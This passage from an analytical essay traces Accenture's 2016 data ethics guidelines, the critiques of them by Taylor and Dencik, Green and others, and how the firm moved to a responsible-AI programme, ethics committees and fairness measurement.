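Some critics argue that Accenture took its principles from biomedical ethics and made individual researchers largely responsible for ethical conduct, without identifying the organisation's duties. They say the paper quotes ACM guidance that data scientists should warn their organisation if it uses data science unethically. They also place Accenture among the firms that treat ethics as a way to win consumer trust.

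The claim about biomedical ethics fits what is known of Metcalf's role. The claim about trust is also fair, since Accenture presented trust as good for business and justified even guideline 9 by the profession's need for "public and client trust". The claim about individuals is only partly right, at least for the version in the summary report. That version assigns four guidelines to data professionals or designers (2, 4, 7 and 9) and three to leaders or organisations (5, 11 and 12), and does not specify who should carry out the other five.

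This correction does not affect Taylor and Dencik's deeper objection, which is that employees can each do careful, lawful work for a company whose business as a whole violates people's rights. People at the two firms that used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016 claimed to have respected research ethics and privacy in their own work. Corporate codes, they argue, offer no guidance on what to do when the business model is the problem. Much of data ethics may amount to choosing "new wallpaper for a building that is on fire" without attention to politics.

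A business model that harms people would in principle violate Guideline 1, but the guidelines give nobody the job of applying it to top executives' decisions. Accenture Labs recommends ethics review for "new products, services, and research programs", so a harmful business that already exists might never be reviewed. If the retailer had charged by location for years, a review of its new app could improve the privacy notice without examining the price of the $70 coat.

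Taylor and Dencik show how much depends on the powers that guideline 11 leaves undefined. Palantir, a data analytics company that works for police and immigration authorities, has an outside board of privacy scholars and an internal civil liberties team. When the researchers asked whether either could veto the company's activities, a director of the internal team replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." Facebook held an ethics review in 2016 and 2017 but excluded its labour practices, despite staff unease about low-paid workers who checked posts for violence and sexual abuse.

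An independent committee at DeepMind Health, a Google-owned business that handled British patients' data, had more freedom. Its members had signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside investigators. They publicly raised concerns about whether the data would stay out of the parent company's profit-making work. The committee was disbanded in 2018. A review board therefore needs both power within the company and protection from it.

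Taylor and Dencik also report the view that companies promote ethics to delay or avoid regulation. Their evidence comes largely from a digital rights campaigner and a philosopher who served on a European expert group. This doesn't establish Accenture's motives, and neither does Guideline 5, because a company that does more than the law requires has less to fear from new laws but can also argue that they are unnecessary.

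Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, cites Accenture's list as an example of principles that are too abstract and "toothless" to change behaviour reliably. Accenture could reply that it meant the guidelines as material for more specific codes. This answers the charge of abstraction, but a specific code still needs someone with the authority to enforce it. Taylor and Dencik point out that precision is also risky, because employees who receive an exact list of harms may feel free to do anything that isn't on it.

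In *Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?*, Washington and Kuo (2020) analysed 15 codes from companies and professional associations and compared them with interviews with 30 community organisers. They found that the codes conflated consumers with society. Accenture's guidelines were not in the sample, and guidelines 1 and 7 mention communities, but the supply-chain questions are mostly about people who disclose data. A first-time visitor to the retailer's site might pay $70 because of what the neighbours bought last year, and the neighbours' consent does not protect that visitor.

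### Whether ethics assessments change projects

These critics mostly studied documents and what people said about corporate ethics. *Brokering Ethics* (Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl, 2025) studied the use of the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of questions from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit organisation. Like Accenture's supply-chain questions, the canvas gives teams prompts for discussion but no instructions about what to do with the answers.

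The researchers interviewed 22 users, all of whom said the canvas had helped identify at least some ethical issues. Two described projects that did not go ahead because the assessment showed they were too risky. Five said the canvas had allowed projects to proceed, because teams found ways to deal with their concerns. But people who ran workshops with the canvas often didn't know whether anyone had acted on the results, and the interviewees' organisations had not formally evaluated whether it led to change. Several interviewees thought a workshop of one to three hours was too short.

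The sample is probably biased towards the canvas. Seven of the interviewees worked for the Open Data Institute, and most of the others had championed the tool in their own organisations. Two of the researchers also worked part-time for the institute. The interviewees' doubts about follow-up therefore deserve more weight than their enthusiasm. Two of them had responded to the problem by building their own versions with compulsory follow-up. One of these two had used the canvas to persuade senior colleagues that ethics needed a formal process, and the team now has to act on the concerns it identifies.

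## How the guidelines were used after 2016 and how Accenture moved to responsible AI

Accenture published the twelve guidelines for others to use in writing their own codes, but no organisation appears to have announced using them this way. Some may have used them without crediting Accenture, or in codes that only their staff can read. The only publicly recorded uses are in teaching, reading lists and criticism.

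### Courses, libraries and critics

Kate Carruthers of the University of New South Wales included the guidelines in her slides in 2017. The online course provider FutureLearn lists all twelve in *Introduction to Data Science for Business* and treats them as part of a data scientist's role. The course gives only the headline sentences, which tell students to account for later uses of data but omit the guidance that those uses should fit what the people who disclosed the data intended. It cites a copy of the summary report at the Analysis & Policy Observatory, an Australian online library. ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants, includes the report in a list of twelve resources, alongside the Open Data Institute's canvas and the British government's own framework.

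None of this shows that anyone adopted the guidelines, because a teacher can present a code as one example among several and a library can hold a report whether or not anyone follows it.

*International data ethics frameworks* (2020), a data.govt.nz discussion paper for a New Zealand advisory group, found that data ethics frameworks had proliferated, mainly in Europe and North America, and that they offered high-level, non-binding principles. Critics treated Accenture's list as typical. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) repeats Green's use of it as an example of abstract principles, and adds that companies' ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects.

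### Who sits on an ethics committee and what it can stop

The best-documented use of the 2016 papers came from Accenture. Ronald Sandler and John Basl, philosophers at Northeastern University, wrote *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019) for the firm and the university's Ethics Institute, with Tiell as Accenture's contact. Their report cites the guidelines and several of the companion papers in its endnotes. It also addresses the main gap in guideline 11, which doesn't specify who should sit on the review or what powers it should have.

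Sandler and Basl draw on the committees that oversee research on people, animals and embryonic stem cells. They don't recommend one kind of committee, because no committee on data or AI had yet established a record of working well. They want technical, ethical, legal and subject-matter experts on a committee, and in some cases members of the public. Their example committee has nine roles, including a consumer advocate, a community representative, a data scientist and the company's own lawyer. To protect members who object to a project, a company can forbid retaliation and keep individual votes anonymous. Neither measure prevents the company from abolishing the committee, as happened to DeepMind Health's review panel.

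The committee could have little power, only advising teams that choose to consult it. At the other extreme, teams would have to consult it, and it could stop research or halt a product launch until they resolved its concerns. Sandler and Basl think the strongest powers may suit only sensitive projects with wide effects, because they could be burdensome and inefficient elsewhere.

Their most useful comparison is with stem-cell research in the United States. The government restricted federal funding for this research in 2001 but made no rules on its distinctive ethical problems. The National Academies, a leading scientific body, brought together experts, whose guidelines led to oversight committees that no federal law required. A field can therefore create its own oversight, though scientists had more reason to defer to the National Academies than Accenture's competitors had to Accenture.

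A weakness of the sample review process is that the project team first decides whether its own work raises significant ethical issues, and so which kind of review it needs. The retailer that charged $70 for a coat in districts with few competing shops could classify its pricing as a routine use of sales data. A fixed rule would be safer, such as Sandler and Basl's suggestion to review any use of data for a purpose other than the original one. That rule would cover the retailer's pricing, because customers gave their addresses for delivery.

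Accenture took a different view of committees in the same year in *Developing a Federal AI Standards Engagement Plan*, its response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. It advised against a committee that only appears at the end of product development, and preferred a group that would find suitable experts and educate teams early on. This avoids reviewing a product when it has become expensive to cancel, but a group that only educates has no power to cancel it. By September 2021, in its *Comments to National Institute of Standards and Technology*, Accenture was suggesting "a centralized board to adjudicate key decisions", which is closer to the strong end of Sandler and Basl's range.

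### Responsible AI as a separate line of work

While Tiell worked on data ethics, Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist with a background in social science, led Accenture's work on responsible AI. Accenture used that term for building and using AI in ways that treat people and society fairly. In an interview with TOPBOTS, a website about AI in business, Chowdhury said that nobody had held the job before and that Accenture "didn't really know what to expect".

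Several of her views resemble the guidelines. She thought that obeying the law was no longer enough, that data reflects social biases, and that it wasn't her job to tell other companies what it means to be ethical. She also joked about companies that start by wanting "Ten Commandments of AI" and then get lost trying to define fairness.

Her team tried to get past that point by measuring fairness. In August 2018, Chowdhury, Tan and colleagues described Accenture's Fairness Evaluation Tool in a paper that the firm later attached to its response to NIST. The tool examines how sensitive characteristics such as gender relate to other data, then checks whether a model's results differ between groups and lets the user adjust those results.

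Suppose 100 men and 100 women who would repay a loan apply to a bank, along with 50 men and 50 women who would default. The bank's model approves 80 of the men who would repay but only 60 of the women, so its true positive rates are 80 and 60 percent, and it fails the test the paper calls equal opportunity. It also approves 20 of the men who would default and 10 of the women, which gives false positive rates of 40 and 20 percent. Men are therefore more likely to be approved whether or not they would repay.

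The tool can equalise leniency by making the model stricter with the favoured group and more lenient with the other. It shows the cost in money because Chowdhury and colleagues wanted data scientists to discuss the choice with the rest of the business. They argue that a bank can gain from the change by avoiding some defaults among men and lending to more women who will repay. But the true rates are hard to know, because a bank never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

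This is much more specific than guideline 7, which tells professionals to reduce unequal effects without defining how to measure them. The tool covers only the first part of the American legal test that inspired it, which is whether a practice affects groups unequally. It doesn't cover whether the business needs the practice or whether there is a reasonable alternative. The team also left out counterfactual fairness, a test of whether a person would get the same decision if they belonged to a different group, partly because it requires knowledge of cause and effect that most data scientists don't have.

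### From principles to a compliance programme

The next major report, *Responsible AI: From principles to practice*, appeared on Accenture's Japanese website on 30 March 2021. Eitel-Porter, Corcoran and Connolly (2021), who wrote the report, summarised it for the trade association techUK. They had spoken to practitioners at 19 organisations on four continents and concluded that some had struggled to turn principles into practice because they underestimated the technical difficulty and the changes that staff would have to make. In a global survey, 58 percent of risk managers saw AI as the largest potential source of unintended effects over the following two years, but only 11 percent felt fully able to assess the risks of using it across an organisation.

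Eitel-Porter and colleagues divided responsible AI into organisational, operational, technical and reputational pillars. In its comments to NIST about six months later, Accenture used four different pillars: principles and governance; risk, policy and control; technology; and culture and training. It defined responsible AI as the ethical, transparent and accountable use of AI, consistent with users' expectations, the organisation's values, and society's laws and norms. In the same comments, it discussed accountability, fairness, transparency, soundness and sustainability, then recommended a separate set of principles called R(AI)S, for responsible, accessible, inclusive and secure.

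Unlike the 2016 guidelines, the comments address how good principles can conflict. Explaining a model in detail, for example, can reveal personal data or help someone attack the model. Accenture asked NIST to consider such conflicts when designing its framework, but did not propose a way to resolve them.

In 2022 Accenture set up a company-wide programme to track where it uses AI, assess the risks and monitor systems after launch. It described the programme in 2024, when it appointed Arnab Chakraborty as its first chief responsible AI officer. The programme is now based on seven principles, explained in *Accenture's blueprint for responsible AI*. Accenture still listed them in September 2026, and they apply to its own AI systems and to its work with clients, partners and suppliers. By contrast, in 2016 it offered guidelines for other organisations' codes without committing to follow them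 itself.

| 2016 guideline | Closest current principle | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Respect for people | Human by design; safety | Reworded: identify and manage effects on people, and mitigate harm. No longer ranked first |
| 2. Later uses of data | None | Dropped |
| 3. History of data and tools | None | Dropped |
| 4. Expected privacy and security | Compliance, data privacy and cybersecurity | Reworded: protection remains, but people's expectations do not |
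| 5. Law as a minimum | Compliance, data privacy and cybersecurity | Partly kept: obey the law, with no mention of going further |
| 6. Wariness about collecting data | None | Dropped |
| 7. Inclusion and exclusion | Fairness | Reworded: models should treat all groups equitably. No duty to listen to communities |
| 8. Explanations for disclosers | Transparency, explainability and accuracy | Reworded: disclose the use of AI and make its outputs and decisions understandable to all |
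| 9. Honest qualifications and peer accountability | None | Dropped |
| 10. Transparent, configurable, accountable, auditable design | Transparency; accountability | Partly kept: no mention of configuring or auditing |
| 11. Ethics review | None | Dropped as a principle, though the programme includes risk assessment |
| 12. Strong governance | Accountability | Kept and made more specific: document roles, policies and responsibilities |
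| No counterpart | Sustainability | New: consider and mitigate effects on the planet |
| No counterpart | Accuracy, within transparency | New as a stated aim |

The current list drops most of what the guidelines covered before the analysis stage: how much data to collect, where it came from and what people thought they were agreeing to. This is partly because the subject changed from data to AI models. Another reason may be the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. It restricts the reuse of personal data and requires companies to limit what they collect, so the principle on compliance covers some of the dropped topics in Europe, but less where the law is weaker.

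Under the fairness principle, the retailer would ask whether some groups pay more, which the supply-chain questions did not cover. But if the retailer set the $70 price with a simple spreadsheet rule, it could deny that it was using AI, whereas the 2016 guidelines would still apply.

### What Accenture's own code requires

Some of the missing material still appears in Accenture's *Code of Business Ethics* (2025). Staff must have appropriate permissions before they use data for analytics or AI, and they must dispose of information securely when they no longer need it. AI systems must be "secure, auditable, transparent and explainable", which brings back the auditability called for in guideline 10. On the web page *Integrity in Action*, the firm also promises to "go beyond mere compliance", much as guideline 5 recommends.

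Employees can lose their jobs for breaking the code, which was never true of the guidelines. The code also offers a helpline for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. This makes it the firmest commitment in the series, though its penalties fall on individuals, as they do in most professional codes. Accenture also wants a framework that allows the decisions of AI systems "to be seen as honest and fair". This could mean that people can inspect the decisions, or only that the decisions look fair. The second reading recalls the firm's definition of digital trust as a belief about a company.

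### Resemblance and descent

Both lists include fairness, openness and accountability, but this doesn't show that one came from the other. The evidence that the two lines of work were connected is stronger. IEEE's profile of Tiell describes his responsible innovation practice as "born out of" more than six years of research into data ethics and digital trust. In its 2019 response to NIST, Accenture wrote that its Responsible Innovation groups included Responsible AI. Together, these suggest that the data ethics research helped to create the part of the firm that then included responsible AI. But the profile probably repeats Tiell's own account, and Accenture's response attributes the groups' principles to a different body, Responsible Business, an internal community of lawyers, technologists and others.

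Both lists may instead have drawn on ideas that were common at the time. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019) analysed 84 documents and found transparency in 73 of them and fairness in 68. Responsibility, privacy and avoiding harm each appeared in more than half. No principle appeared in all 84, and the shared terms had different meanings in different documents. Anyone who wrote a list of AI principles after 2019 would probably have included these five without reading Accenture's earlier papers. Chowdhury's account fits this explanation. The influences she named to TOPBOTS were the common formula of fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability, and the impact assessments that Kate Crawford of the research institute AI Now had written about.

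The table also suggests that the current principles did not come directly from the guidelines, because the guidelines' more distinctive ideas, such as attention to later uses, the history of data and restraint in collecting it, disappeared. The ideas that remain are mostly ones found everywhere. Accenture hadn't forgotten the history of data, since its 2021 comments recommend checking the provenance of training data. On balance, the practice has a documented link to the 2016 research, but the seven principles do not.

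### Ranked values instead of principles

The clearest later use of the guidelines is outside Accenture's own publications, in *Principles to practice* (Tiell and Pesce Ares, 2022), a paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. It reuses part of the explanation of guideline 1 almost word for word. In 2016 Tiell had called potential harm "the paramount consideration". The 2022 paper repeats the phrase in its discussion of AI and adds that harm can occur at scale.

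Yet Tiell and Pesce Ares, who both worked for Accenture, are less confident about lists of principles. They write that stating values and principles is only the first step and "in many ways the easiest one". They argue that without practical and measurable commitments, principles amount to platitudes and "ethics washing". Critics had made a similar argument about the 2016 list.

They propose pairs of values in which one ranks above the other, an idea they take from a 2001 manifesto on software development. Minimising harm ranks above maximising value, collecting relevant data above collecting everything possible, and informed consent above exploratory use. Another pair ranks value for the people who disclose data above value for those who collect it. This brings back the idea that people should get a clearer return for their data, which was in Accenture's January 2016 report but not in the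 guidelines.

A ranking helps a team more than a list in which eleven of the twelve guidelines have equal weight. A product manager who wants to keep customer records in case they become useful can see that Tiell and Pesce Ares prefer data with an expiry date. But most of their pairs rank a value above a temptation. It is harder to choose between two values that both rank first in their own pairs, such as when a dating app has to collect data on race to find out whether it treats people fairly.

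One of the pairs could even make a harmful decision look responsible. Tiell and Pesce Ares prefer modelling groups of people over individuals to reduce the personal data that companies hold. A retailer that set prices by district would be following this advice, but people in districts with few shops would still pay $70.

It is also unclear how binding the rankings are. Tiell and Pesce Ares write that choosing to minimise harm over short-term revenue is "always the right choice" for a company that puts its stakeholders first, but also that the deliberation behind a decision matters more than where it lands between two values. So a company could deliberate at length, choose short-term revenue and claim to have followed the method.

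### Insurance and the business case

In 2016, Accenture Labs forecast that insurers would sell digital ethics policies. It is unclear whether any had begun to do so by 2026. Accenture uses "ethics" to mean more than obeying the law, so such a policy would have to cover the consequences of lawful but wrong conduct, such as the loss of customers after a newspaper exposed it. Cover only for an AI system's mistakes, or for lawsuits over them, would not fulfil the forecast.

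Such a policy could undermine the business argument for ethics. The company that could earn $10 million from a harmful use of data, for example, has a one in three chance of being caught and losing $50 million. A policy that paid $45 million of that loss would reduce the company's own expected loss from about $17 million to less than $2 million. An insurer that knew of the plan would charge at least $15 million for this cover, so the company would still be better off not going ahead. An insurer that didn't know might charge $2 million, and the company would profit from going ahead. Insurance would therefore encourage good conduct only if insurers inspected how their customers used data. They would then be, in effect, outside reviewers who could raise prices or refuse cover.

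Accenture has continued to argue that ethics is profitable. Eitel-Porter and colleagues reported that companies with the right structures, including responsible AI, had earned nearly three times the return on their AI investments, though such companies may simply be better managed. Companies surveyed for Accenture's *Responsible AI: From compliance to confidence* estimated that becoming a pioneer in responsible AI would raise AI-related revenue by 18 percent on average. Like the survey behind the 2016 report, this one recorded executives' expectations.

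The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a playbook that Accenture helped to write, calls responsible AI "the critical differentiator", the term Accenture Labs had used for trust. It also reports that less than 1 percent of organisations have put responsible AI into practice in a comprehensive and forward-looking way. If the commercial advantage were as large and certain as Accenture suggests, more would probably have done so.
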